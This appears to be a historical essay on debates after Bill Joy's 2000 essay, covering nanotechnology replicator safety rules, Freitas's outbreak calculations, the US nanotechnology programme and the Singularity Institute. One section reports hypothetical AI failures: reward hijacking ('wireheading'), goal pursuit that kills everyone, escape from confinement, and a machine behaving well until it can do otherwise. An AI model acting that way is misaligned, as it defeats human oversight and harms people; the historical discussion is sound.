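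His first example was a guideline, proposed by the Foresight Institute, that researchers should not build anything able to copy itself in the natural environment. His second was that they could refuse to build a replicator that carried its own instructions. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to receive its instructions from a central computer, so an escaped machine could not reproduce, and the operator could stop all the machines by switching off the signal. Living things can't work this way, since every bacterium contains its own DNA.

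This is a better proposal than Joy's because it specifies what engineers should not build. It also gives up little, since factories don't need machines that can survive in the wild. But it deals mainly with accidents, and Joy was most afraid of terrorists and madmen. A terrorist would not choose a germ that could multiply only with permission. Max More, who liked the idea, conceded that less careful developers would ignore it. Kurzweil therefore added regulation, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance. Like Joy's plan, his would take away some of people's privacy, though he wrote much less about that than Joy had.

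Vernor Vinge wrote in his letter to *Wired* that a ban was probably a bad one if its enforcers would need to keep the forbidden technology. This would be true of a ban on replicators, for example, if only a swarm of police replicators could detect an illegal one.

Kurzweil found some comfort in how little damage computer viruses had done. People had once feared that they would destroy computer networks, but he put the damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of having computers. He expected a much stronger response to replicators that could kill. But antivirus companies usually study a virus after it has infected somebody, and the victims can restore their files from a backup. Neither helps much against a disease that kills before anyone has identified it.

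After explaining their positions, Kurzweil and Joy were fairly close. Kurzweil said that they both wanted technology to progress and differed only over the "granularity" of what to give up. That was a generous reading of the essay, in which Joy had talked about forgoing knowledge without making such fine distinctions.

### Brown and Duguid on society

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social scientist at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked everyone except technologists. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of "tunnel vision". They noted that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither group noticed the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that would slow the technology down. In their longer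 reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) added that experts in 1974 had expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100.

They thought the same thing was happening to genetic engineering. It had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but then European groups put legal and political obstacles in its way, protesters in India attacked companies that sold modified seeds, consumers boycotted modified food, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Joy had written that the world was heading into the future with "no brakes", which also puzzled Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking system. He wrote to *Wired* that he more often wondered where the accelerator was.

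Brown and Duguid's examples are good evidence that technology does not develop by itself. They are less reassuring about the dangers Joy had in mind. Shoppers can refuse to buy modified food, but a boycott cannot stop someone from growing a germ in secret. Campaigners against nuclear power had decades to organise and could point to two major accidents. Relinquishment is also a social restraint of the kind that Brown and Duguid said Joy had overlooked. They came close to admitting this when they called him part of the process by which society reacts to danger.

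Brown and Duguid used Thomas Malthus as their main historical warning. In the 1790s Malthus assumed that population would double every 25 years while food production grew by a fixed amount. Over two centuries, or eight doublings, the population would grow 256-fold and the food supply only ninefold. In fact the population grew about sixfold, and farming kept pace. In 2000 Brown and Duguid called his forecast a "self-unfulfilling" prophecy, meaning that Malthus had helped to prevent the future he predicted. In 2001 they blamed him for the cruelty of the nineteenth-century Poor Laws. The second account is more convincing. His forecast failed because farming improved and families became smaller, and Brown and Duguid offered no evidence that either change was a response to him.

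Their argument about replication was stronger, and most of Joy's critics missed it. Anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, and Merkle told them that artificial replicators would be delicate and would work only in conditions their makers controlled. This makes grey goo less likely, because an assembler that could work anywhere would be much harder to build than one that worked only in a tank. The argument is less reassuring about disease. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, but it can still kill nearly everyone it infects. Leslie had pointed out that when myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits. A person who designed a disease as a weapon might not care how long it lasted.

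Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the steps after the first few were trivial. This was a fair criticism of Joy on nanotechnology. They believed that simulations had shown molecular machines to be possible in theory, which was more than most chemists would grant, but nobody had a plan for building one. They were less careful about computers. They wrote that robots were unable to learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. They also cited a poll at a robotics conference at MIT, where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. That rating was rash because the question set no time limit. Computers now learn from examples and converse fluently in dozens of languages, so Brown and Duguid's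 doubts about computers have proved much less accurate than their doubts about molecular machines.

### Lanier on software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought computers worked too badly to take over the world. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) agreed that chips were getting faster at an astonishing rate but denied that programs were improving with them. He gave the example of his new laptop, which took all night to index his files, although a far less powerful one had taken an hour ten years earlier.

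Lanier gave several reasons. Many tasks take more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles. One part of a machine can outgrow another, as his hard disk had outgrown the connection to it. Large programs contain old code that nobody dares to remove and that new code has to fit with. Above all, software is "brittle", meaning it breaks before it bends. "If every little thing isn't perfect, it breaks," he told the Californian website MetroActive. He thought a Windows crash would probably save humanity if robots ever set out to consume it. Instead of Joy's world without people, he foresaw a "planet of helpdesks" on which nearly everybody had a job keeping computers running.

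Others made a similar point. Jim Davies, a graduate student in Georgia, wrote in a letter to *Wired* (also in Davies, *Letters to the Editor*) that the shortage was of understanding, not computing power, and that much advanced AI research did not tax existing machines. Michael Dertouzos of MIT said that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, called this shortsighted and replied that machines were already getting smarter.

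Kurzweil thought such sceptics wrongly assumed that progress would continue at its present speed. In *Promise + Peril* he estimated that the pace of change was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate. That total uses the rate at the end of each decade for the whole decade. If the pace rises steadily, the total is nearer 15,000, though neither figure means much because there is no unit for measuring technological progress.

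Lanier was right about the software people wrote by hand in 2000, but wrong that faster hardware would not help. Neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples instead of following a programmer's rules, improved greatly when researchers gave them more data and computing power. Lanier had considered this possibility and dismissed it because he thought that any part of a system that can change quickly can't change very much.

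Lanier also overlooked that Joy had begun from the same observation. Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and said they were "not nearly there yet". Lanier concluded that the dangerous machines would never work, whereas Joy thought they might work well enough to copy themselves but not well enough to do as their makers intended. Bad software is a reason to doubt a forecast of superhuman robots, but it does not rule out the danger of a badly programmed replicator.

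### Politics, and Joy's answers

Some readers objected more to the possible consequences of relinquishment than to Joy's claims about the dangers. Peter Trei, a software engineer at a security company, told *Wired* that the essay was "manna from heaven" for people who wanted to tighten control over others. George Gilder, whose conference had led to the essay, attacked Joy from the right in *The American Spectator* in 2001. He and Richard Vigilante argued that relinquishment would give the political left a new case for government control of the economy. This objection did not make the dangers less real, but Joy had left himself open to it, since it is hard to imagine who but governments could inspect every laboratory and computer network in the world.

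Some nanotechnology enthusiasts were less alarmed. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) expected humanity to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes", a forecast he seems to have meant as optimistic.

Joy left Sun in September 2003 and later became a venture capitalist. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview in *Wired* that December, Reiss (2003) asked him whether the criticism had affected him. "Not really," he said. "Very few of them were well-considered." He stood by everything he had written, though he pointed out that the magazine had chosen the title. He also wished online readers could tell more easily which parts of the essay were by the Unabomber.

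Joy admitted that he had left out solutions on purpose, because with them the essay "wouldn't have been as striking". He had published a short list of them in the *Washington Post* soon after the essay appeared, and wished it had received more attention. The admission is damaging because many of his critics had complained that he offered no practical remedy, and he could hardly call them careless for noticing a deliberate omission.

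By then Joy had also retreated from the vast inspection system in his essay. He said that he was not asking the government to do it, that centralised schemes did not work, and that scientists should police themselves, with an oath and help from international organisations. This answers Gilder and Vigilante's criticism better than it addresses the original problem, because Joy had been worried about people who would not take an oath seriously. He did make a good economic point when Reiss asked why investors were still putting money into genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He replied that they would not have to pay the bill if something went wrong.

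Joy thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made people pay attention, but he wasn't sure they had learned the right lessons. He expected scientists to accept limits only after a catastrophe. He had written two books to follow the essay and published neither. He thought people no longer needed the first, a wake-up call, and he was not satisfied with the remedies in the second.

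## 1999 to 2004: safety rules, calculations and new institutes

When Bill Joy's essay appeared in *Wired*, the Foresight Institute had been working for a year on safety rules for molecular manufacturing, and the drafters were still debating whether the rules were ready to publish. Twelve people had begun the work at a workshop in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999. They included Drexler, Christine Peterson, Ralph Merkle, Greg Burch of the Extropians and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. None of the chemists who had criticised Drexler took part.

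In May 2000 the Foresight Institute invited Joy to discuss the draft, and he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the public version on 14 June. That version mentions only possible insurance discounts for developers who follow the rules.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute's main rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Several other rules described ways to ensure this. A replicator could depend on a fuel that doesn't occur in nature, or on an artificial "vitamin", a substance it needed and only its keepers could supply. If it escaped, its supply would run out. Designers could also give each machine a date when it would stop working. Every system of replicators was to leave records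 that would let an investigator trace the copies.

A safe machine might not stay safe if its copies varied and the hardier ones multiplied, as happens when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The Guidelines therefore discouraged evolution and proposed encrypting any blueprint that a machine carried. A bacterium with one miscopied letter of DNA usually still works, and occasionally works better. With suitable encryption, one wrong digit would garble the whole blueprint, so a faulty copy would fail instead of becoming a new variety. Freitas and Merkle report that Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the document and wondered whether living cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses. He thought the rules as a whole might be "a bit too cautious".

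Merkle's broadcast architecture, which he published in 1994 and Kurzweil later recommended in his answer to Joy, goes further by keeping the blueprint outside the machine. A full-sized computer sends out the instructions one step at a time, for instance as pressure pulses in the surrounding liquid. Each assembler needs only a receiver and enough circuitry to turn a signal into a movement of its arm. Huge numbers of assemblers receive the same signal and make the same movement together. The operator changes the broadcast to make a different product.

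An assembler without its own memory and computer should also be easier to design, because those parts would take up much of so small a machine. This gives honest engineers a selfish reason to choose the safe version. Few safety rules offer such an incentive. A dishonest engineer could still try to shrink the computer and put it back.

Foresight expected researchers and companies to adopt the rules voluntarily. Its model was the guidelines on recombinant DNA that the National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s. Privately funded biologists had followed those guidelines voluntarily, but laboratories that took the agency's money were required to follow them. Biologists had also been writing rules for experiments they could already do. James Von Ehr, the head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wanted grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines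 before they funded advanced work. Zyvex was the first company to support the Guidelines, though it employed Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had helped to write them.

The Guidelines proposed to keep the tools of molecular manufacturing away from anyone who would not sign up, but did not say who would guard them. The drafters as a group did not endorse a treaty. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Max More made the same objection to relinquishment, and it applies equally to voluntary rules. Reynolds gave the example of Britain, which banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and was later attacked by German missiles rather than attacking Germany with its own. Freitas (2006) quotes this with approval in *Molecular Manufacturing*. It is a poor example, because the V-2 came from an enormous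 state programme, and British hobbyists were unlikely to have built such a missile first.

### Freitas calculates an outbreak

The Guidelines called for research into how large the risks were. Freitas (2000) had just begun such research in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, where he examined how fast replicators could eat the living world, a process he called ecophagy. In *Thinking about nanotech accidents*, Foresight suggested that people coming to its next members' meeting read or skim the paper first.

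Drexler's designs were made largely of carbon in diamond-like forms. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon and burns, so it would give such machines both material and fuel. Ordinary rock has very little of either. Freitas estimated the total mass of living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.

In his doubling example, Drexler had assumed that each replicator contained a billion atoms and took 1,000 seconds to copy itself. Freitas thought that a minimal machine, with two arms and a simple computer, would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, one such machine and its copies would use up the carbon in the biosphere after about 109 doublings, or about three hours. The copies would also have to spread, and if they drifted from a single place on a wind of 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker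 who released them at 10,000 places could cut that to six hours.

Heat is a much more serious obstacle. Machines that break chemical bonds and make new ones waste energy, and Freitas used a figure from *Nanosystems* of about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. If replicators converted the second half of the biosphere in 100 seconds, they would give off heat about 14,000 times as fast as the Earth receives it from the sun, and the remaining biomass would burn before they could use it.

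They would therefore have to work slowly enough for the planet to radiate the heat into space. The power that the Earth's surface radiates is

P = 4πR²εσT⁴

where R is the Earth's radius, ε is a number close to one that measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the absolute temperature. Sunlight already accounts for 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. If the average temperature rises by about 4 °C, the surface can shed roughly another 10¹⁶ watts, about a thousand times the power that humanity was using in 2000. Freitas allowed 100 megajoules for every kilogram of the biosphere, or 5 × 10²³ joules in all. Dividing the heat by the power gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which is about 20 months. He chose 4 °C because he thought climate scientists would notice a rise of that size at once. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter and give themselves away sooner.

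Freitas's estimate of 20 months is too long by his own figures. Elsewhere in the paper, he calculated that burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumed for that estimate. Replicators could get the rest of their energy from sunlight, but this would not warm the planet further because his model already has the ground absorbing all the sunlight. With 10²³ joules, the same division gives about four months.

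A slow outbreak would be harder to detect. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere a year to outpace plant regrowth. At the lower rate, the replicators' waste heat would be less than a thousandth of the incoming sunlight, and satellites looking for warmth would probably miss it. Somebody would have to look for the machines in samples of soil, water and leaves from all over the world. But an outbreak that slow would take centuries, which leaves plenty of time to find it.

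Some of Freitas's other cases are more alarming than his summary, in which he promised early detection in all of them. In one, solar-powered replicators made from carbon dioxide and other gases in the air float in the atmosphere and block out the sun. He calculated that after 1.85 days they would dim the sky by 1 per cent, enough for existing instruments to detect, and that the sky would be completely opaque about three and a half hours later. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of net-carrying robots from each of a million sites to sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. He thought that more sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but that the robots would have to be ready in advance.

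In another case, an attacker lets replicators multiply quietly, then switches them from copying to killing. Waste heat from copying gives no warning of the second stage, and Freitas conceded that defenders who waited until the killing began would lose most of their advantages.

He recommended infrared satellites to look for hot spots, a long research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and copy themselves. The proposed moratorium went further than anything in the Guidelines.

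### Finney's objections

Hal Finney, who had been among Joy's sharper critics, replied within weeks on the Extropians' list. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for supplying hard numbers, but complained about his paper's title and criticized its assumptions. The 20-month case makes sense only if the replicators stay cool to avoid notice, and Finney thought it absurd that anyone could fail to notice them. He imagined people still waiting for the thermometer to rise and wrote, "Hey, we just lost New York." He preferred a hotter case in the same paper, with an average temperature of 27 °C, in which the last 17 doublings take about seven months.

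Even the seven months depend on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had estimated it for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy, but someone designing a stealthy weapon would try hard to save it. Green plants need only about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler and Merkle thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. At that figure, according to Freitas's table, the final doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the water in living things. Freitas reasonably answered that early machines would be wasteful and that nobody knew how to build efficient ones, although nobody knew how to build the wasteful ones either.

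The conclusion also requires someone able to act on the warning. Freitas imagined 10²¹ microscopic robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney saw a mismatch between defenders who had some of the most sophisticated machines imaginable and attackers whose replicators were less efficient than grass. Joy, who had already rejected Drexler's active shield, told Freitas later in 2000 that such a defence looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

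Finney suspected that Foresight had made a political decision to play down grey goo and that the paper was part of it. Freitas worked for a company that hoped to build assemblers, which lends this some support, but the paper's call for a worldwide moratorium was unlikely to reassure people. Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the paper for the web, accused Finney of the "Scientific American pitfall", which meant attacking an author's style because one has no answer on the technology. This was unfair, because Finney had called the title a minor matter and spent most of his message on energy and defence.

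Another reply on the list argued that there might be no safe path to nanotechnology even if Freitas was right in every detail. The first weapons to matter would be better jet fighters, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons. People would have to survive those before anyone could attack the biosphere.

### "Safe Exponential Manufacturing"

Drexler made much the same point four years later in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, the research director of a small group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The journal *Nanotechnology* published it on 9 June 2004.

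Phoenix and Drexler argued that production could grow as quickly as in *Engines of Creation* without any machine that copied itself. In the factory they described, tiny arms fixed to a frame would make small parts, and larger arms would join these into bigger ones until the product was large enough for a person to pick up. That product might be the components of another factory. Blacksmiths similarly use tools to make other tools, without any tool copying itself. The centre's press release, *Grey Goo in Perspective* (Treder, 2004), compared an arm removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

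The centre also listed what a runaway replicator would need, in a passage that Freitas reprinted in 2006. It would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, contain its own blueprints and the computers to read them, break down whatever it came across, and build copies of itself from the material. A factory arm does only the building. An engineer would not add all the other abilities by accident, and a manufacturer would gain nothing from them.

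This is a good argument about accidents in factories. It applies the idea behind the broadcast architecture on a larger scale, since the factory gets its purified materials from outside and its parts cannot work alone. But it assumes that people choose the factory design, and Phoenix and Drexler did not claim that everyone would. They wrote that dangerous replicators remained possible, though difficult, and that building them "can and should be prohibited". They also left open whether the factory would work, a question chemists were then disputing with Drexler.

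Later that year the Foresight Institute put the idea into version 4 of its Guidelines, as a rule that manufacturing systems should not use self-replicating machines. The new version asked researchers, companies and governments to score their own compliance with each rule from 0 to 5. Nobody had a self-replicating machine, so any laboratory could have given itself the top score on that rule.

### How a clarification became a retraction

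Journalists had several press releases. In his, Treder warned that misuse of molecular manufacturing remained "a significant danger". Foresight used the headline *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) on its website. The Institute of Physics, which published the journal, titled its release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) and wrote that Drexler "admits" self-replicating machines are not vital. The Institute warned about an arms race or war later in the release, but a reader who stopped after the opening would have thought Drexler was confessing to a mistake.

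Many seem to have done so. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Civilisation safe as nanobot threat fades", according to *Nanotech is Safe*, a post on the nanotechnology consultant Tim Harper's website. The post also reports that scientists took the paper as an admission that Drexler's original vision was fundamentally flawed, while environmentalists compared it to Monsanto finding that modified crops are good for people. University of Toronto Magazine wrote that Drexler had "consigned" the grey goo scenario to myth. The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs* said he had "thoroughly backed away" from it, then added that he had been calling it extremely unlikely for a decade.

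In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) quoted the *Sydney Morning Herald*, which said he had announced that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology. Two sentences later, the newspaper said he had described a far more serious danger. Drexler wrote that people had called him both a supporter and an opponent of nanotechnology before, but not usually in the same paragraph.

The newspapers were partly right, because Drexler had written in 1986 that grey goo could result from "a simple laboratory accident", and the 2004 paper abandoned that claim. But he had never said that runaway replicators were impossible or that the technology was safe. He had also dropped the small free-living assembler long before the headlines, having described factory-like systems in *Nanosystems* in 1992. The scientists were also wrong to conclude that his plan failed because it no longer needed replicators,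 though it may still fail for other reasons.

Drexler still feared what people would choose to do with the technology "in a world dominated by economic and strategic competition". Phoenix expected factories that could produce powerful weapons in unprecedented quantities, and he thought this could lead to an unstable arms race and a devastating war. The weapons would not need to copy themselves, but this scenario still involves the fast growth that made grey goo frightening. If each factory took one day to build another, an owner who started with one would have about a million after 20 days. A rival who started a week later would have less than a hundredth as many.

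Drexler blamed the name "grey goo" for some of the trouble. He thought fewer people would have remembered the scenario if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". In 2008 he was still correcting the record, in a comment on a journal's website headed *No gooey nonsense*.

### The Singularity Institute

Freitas thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on his paper. Soon afterwards, in the summer of 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Its purpose was to build a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design until it became superintelligent.

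Yudkowsky described how such a program might work in a long document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. It was to include a short paper on keeping the machine friendly. He spent eight months on that paper, and it grew to twice the length of the rest of the document. The Singularity Institute released it for comment in April 2001, and the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed in June. Drexler wrote in an endorsement that the institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

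Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence, and the work did not persuade him to slow down. But he no longer thought it safe to rely on a clever machine to work out for itself what was right. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

It also warned readers against learning about AI from films. Yudkowsky argued that people resent their masters and want power because evolution made them that way, and that a machine would not feel the same unless somebody built it to. But a machine without malice could still be deadly. In one of his examples, an AI given the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem and kills everyone in the process. He called this a "subgoal stomp",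 because a step towards the goal destroys things that matter far more. He also discussed "wireheading", in which a machine built to seek a reward signal learns to send the signal to itself and stops working on the task.

Vinge had argued that neither confinement nor fixed rules would control a machine much more intelligent than the people in charge of it. Yudkowsky agreed, and tried to design an AI that would not want to escape. He proposed that the AI should treat the goals its programmers gave it as fallible evidence of what they meant. It would then have a reason to accept corrections, because they would help it learn what the programmers had intended.

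The proposal is subtler than a list of prohibitions, but it leaves open the hard question of what the corrected goals should be, and Yudkowsky's answer kept changing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) redefined the aim as roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He joked that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight", and then noted that the insight had taken two days.

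Like Foresight, the Singularity Institute published guidelines and distrusted legislators. Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problem. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called this neglect of politics "a fundamental error" in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He had a strong point, because being good at building a machine does not make anyone careful with it. Foresight had at least considered using insurance and research grants to influence people less conscientious than its own members.

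### What each group could calculate

Freitas could put numbers on an outbreak because any replicator would need carbon and energy and would give off heat. His answer of 20 months was doubtful, but his method let Finney identify the figure that mattered and work out what happened if that figure was wrong. The calculations did not give the probability that anyone would build a replicator. Phoenix and Drexler claimed that nobody would have a reason to, but this was a judgement about people that no calculation supported.

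Yudkowsky had much less to work with. Physics limits how fast a computer can run, but the limit is so far above the speed of a brain that it rules out very little. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when hardware might match the brain, but their estimates could not be used to predict what a machine would try to do. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not include an estimate of how fast it would happen. Yudkowsky could describe ways for a goal to go wrong, but he could not estimate how likely each was or how long people would have to react.

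The rules likewise differed in whether anyone could check compliance. An inspector with a good enough microscope could find out whether a replicator contained its own blueprint, but nobody could inspect a program for Friendliness, because a machine might behave well only until it had the chance to do something else. The failures Yudkowsky warned of have turned out to be easier to produce than those Freitas warned of. AI researchers now often see programs exploit mistakes in their reward signals, while nobody has built a replicator that can live in the wild.

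## 1999 to 2006: how the US nanotechnology programme dealt with the warnings

The people who wrote safety rules for replicators, or calculated how fast an outbreak might spread, worked mostly for small institutes and a start-up company. Meanwhile, the US government was beginning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, almost none of it on Drexler's kind. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates this spending, in January 2000, about seven weeks before Joy's essay went on sale. An Act put the NNI into law in 2003, and some later accounts mistakenly give that year as its start.

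### Selling the programme

*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) traces the NNI to a campaign by Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation. In 1997 the government was already spending $115 million on nanoscale research, but a dozen agencies shared the money and had no common plan. Roco argued that Japan and Europe were better organised. His argument suited Congress because, with the Cold War over, politicians now justified science budgets by economic competition instead of defence. On 11 March 1999 Roco presented a plan for about $500 million a year to Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, who advised on technology and the economy. His plan beat the competing proposals.

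Roco wanted to rid the subject of exaggerated claims, but the campaign included many. Lane had told Congress in 1998 to expect manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray says came straight from Drexler. A brochure for the public, *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, promised "unprecedented control over the material world". Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, thought its optimism so ignorant of history that it "borders on the quaint". Richard Smalley, the Nobel laureate from Rice University, told a House committee in June 1999 that somebody bold should "put a flag in the ground" for nanotechnology.

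Clinton made his announcement at Caltech, where Feynman had taught. He asked the audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find a tumour only a few cells across. McCray sees Drexler's influence in this speech too, but none of these three examples requires an assembler. The slogan about shaping the world atom by atom is better evidence of that influence, and anyone who took it literally had good reason to ask about replicators as well.

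Joy's essay appeared while Congress was considering the budget. At a Senate hearing in May 2000, Christopher Bond of Missouri mentioned the "hysteria and fear" that surrounded genetically modified food, and the NNI's supporters could easily imagine nanotechnology provoking the same reaction. But Bond mainly doubted whether several agencies could run one programme. His colleague Barbara Mikulski complained that hardly anyone had heard of nanotechnology. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's fears influenced the debate. Semiconductor companies lobbied for the programme, and Senator Trent Lott hoped some of the money would reach Mississippi. Congress approved $465 million for 2001, 72 per cent more than the year before.

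Spending reached $774 million in 2003 (Khushf 2004, *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*) and $961 million in 2004, more than eight times the 1997 figure. Some scientists got a share by relabelling their work as nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz counted 378 papers with "nano" in the title in 1990 and 23,015 in 2003, and suspected that part of the increase was opportunism. Khushf, a philosopher, reports that even some directors of nanotechnology centres admitted, "with a whisper and a wink", that the word meant only a range of sizes. Thousands of researchers were now using a word that many people had first heard in stories about runaway replicators.

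### The workshop of September 2000

From the start, the NNI's founders promised to pay for research on how nanotechnology would affect society. The National Science Foundation held a two-day workshop on the subject in September 2000, six months after Joy's essay appeared. Bennett and Sarewitz, one of whom attended, call it "wide-ranging and ill-focused". According to the introduction to the published papers, social research would "boost the NNI's success". A later chapter expressed the hope that it would help policymakers make "necessary course corrections". These two aims would conflict if the research found a reason to slow down.

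Tenner (2001), in the workshop paper *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, saw Joy's fears as characteristic of their time. New technology had always inspired both utopians and prophets of doom, but Tenner thought alarm from "the leaders of change" was new.

Smalley was less patient. In a statement excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he compared the fear of self-copying robots to the story of the forbidden fruit. He called the robots "an impossible, childish fantasy" and said that the NNI should go forward and that nobody should let "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare people away from nanotechnology. His only reason for calling the robots impossible was that building complex molecules is far subtler than the dreamers realised.

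Bennett and Sarewitz noticed that some of the NNI's defenders answered Joy by saying that his replicators were impossible, while others said that nobody could stop the research anyway. Bennett and Sarewitz suspected that the first answer came largely from reluctance to accept Joy's conclusion. If replicators could run out of control, there would be a strong case for giving up some research, which most scientists found unthinkable.

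Bennett and Sarewitz admitted that they were speculating, and their explanation fits Smalley poorly. He had told *Technology Review* early in 1999, a year before Joy's article appeared, that a machine could not control all the atoms around a reaction. He already had his objection, though fear of relinquishment may explain why he later became much ruder about the idea.

McCray calls the effort to separate real nanoscience from Drexler's visions a classic example of boundary work, which is what members of a profession do to mark who counts as a real scientist. Professional jealousy can motivate boundary work, but so can a sincere belief that the outsider is wrong. Finding out whether Drexler was wrong requires looking at the chemistry.

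### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley published his argument in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in a special issue of *Scientific American* in September 2001. He asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and replied, "The simple answer is never". The magazine had quarrelled with Foresight in 1996, but it also gave Drexler an article in the issue.

Smalley argued that atoms do not bond in isolation. The electrons that hold a molecule together respond to the exact position of every atom nearby, so an arm that brings in a new atom also disturbs the atoms already there. To keep complete control, the machine would need another arm for each of them. But the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, and the arms' fingers are made of atoms too, so there isn't enough room. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. The sticky fingers problem is that an atom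 will bond to the finger holding it and often won't come off in the right place. Finney (2001), in *SciAm*, copied out these passages for other enthusiasts and told them that they contained little new.

The fat fingers argument works against a machine that has to hold every atom. Chemists never have that much control, and they don't need it, because the molecules' own bonds hold most of the atoms in place during a reaction. The sticky fingers argument fails when the object under construction holds an atom more tightly than the tool does, because the tool can then let go. In May 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University used only the mechanical force of a microscope tip to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another in the gap. So Smalley had shown that many reactions would fail, but not that all of them would.

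George Whitesides, the Harvard chemist who had been unenthusiastic about Drexler's ideas in 1999, wrote for the same issue. In *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001), he argued that living cells already contain better molecular machines than any futurist had imagined, and that they work on different principles from gears and robot arms. A tiny submarine in the bloodstream, for instance, would have trouble steering because water molecules would constantly knock it about. He also thought that the idea of a machine able to put any atom anywhere depended on the hardest problems in manufacturing already having been solved.

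That last complaint is fair, and it resembles what Garfinkel and Atkins had said in the 1990s. The comparison with cells is a good guide to where to begin, but it is weaker as an argument against assemblers. Evolution can produce a new machine only through small changes to living organisms, so the lack of diamond gears in nature is little evidence of whether an engineer could make one.

### The letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*

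Drexler replied with an open letter to Smalley in April 2003. McCullagh forwarded it to a mailing list with a note that several dozen researchers, officials and journalists had received copies (*Eric Drexler on nanotechnology warnings*, 2003). Smalley agreed to answer, and the American Chemical Society's magazine printed four letters on 1 December in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

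Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He repeated what he had told Garfinkel in 1990, that an assembler would position reactive molecules, not single atoms, and added that "like enzymes and ribosomes" it would do so without "Smalley fingers". This is a strong reply to the 2001 article, because a ribosome builds proteins with great accuracy and has no finger for each atom. But it was a little unfair to call the fingers Smalley's invention, given how *Engines of Creation* had described assemblers.

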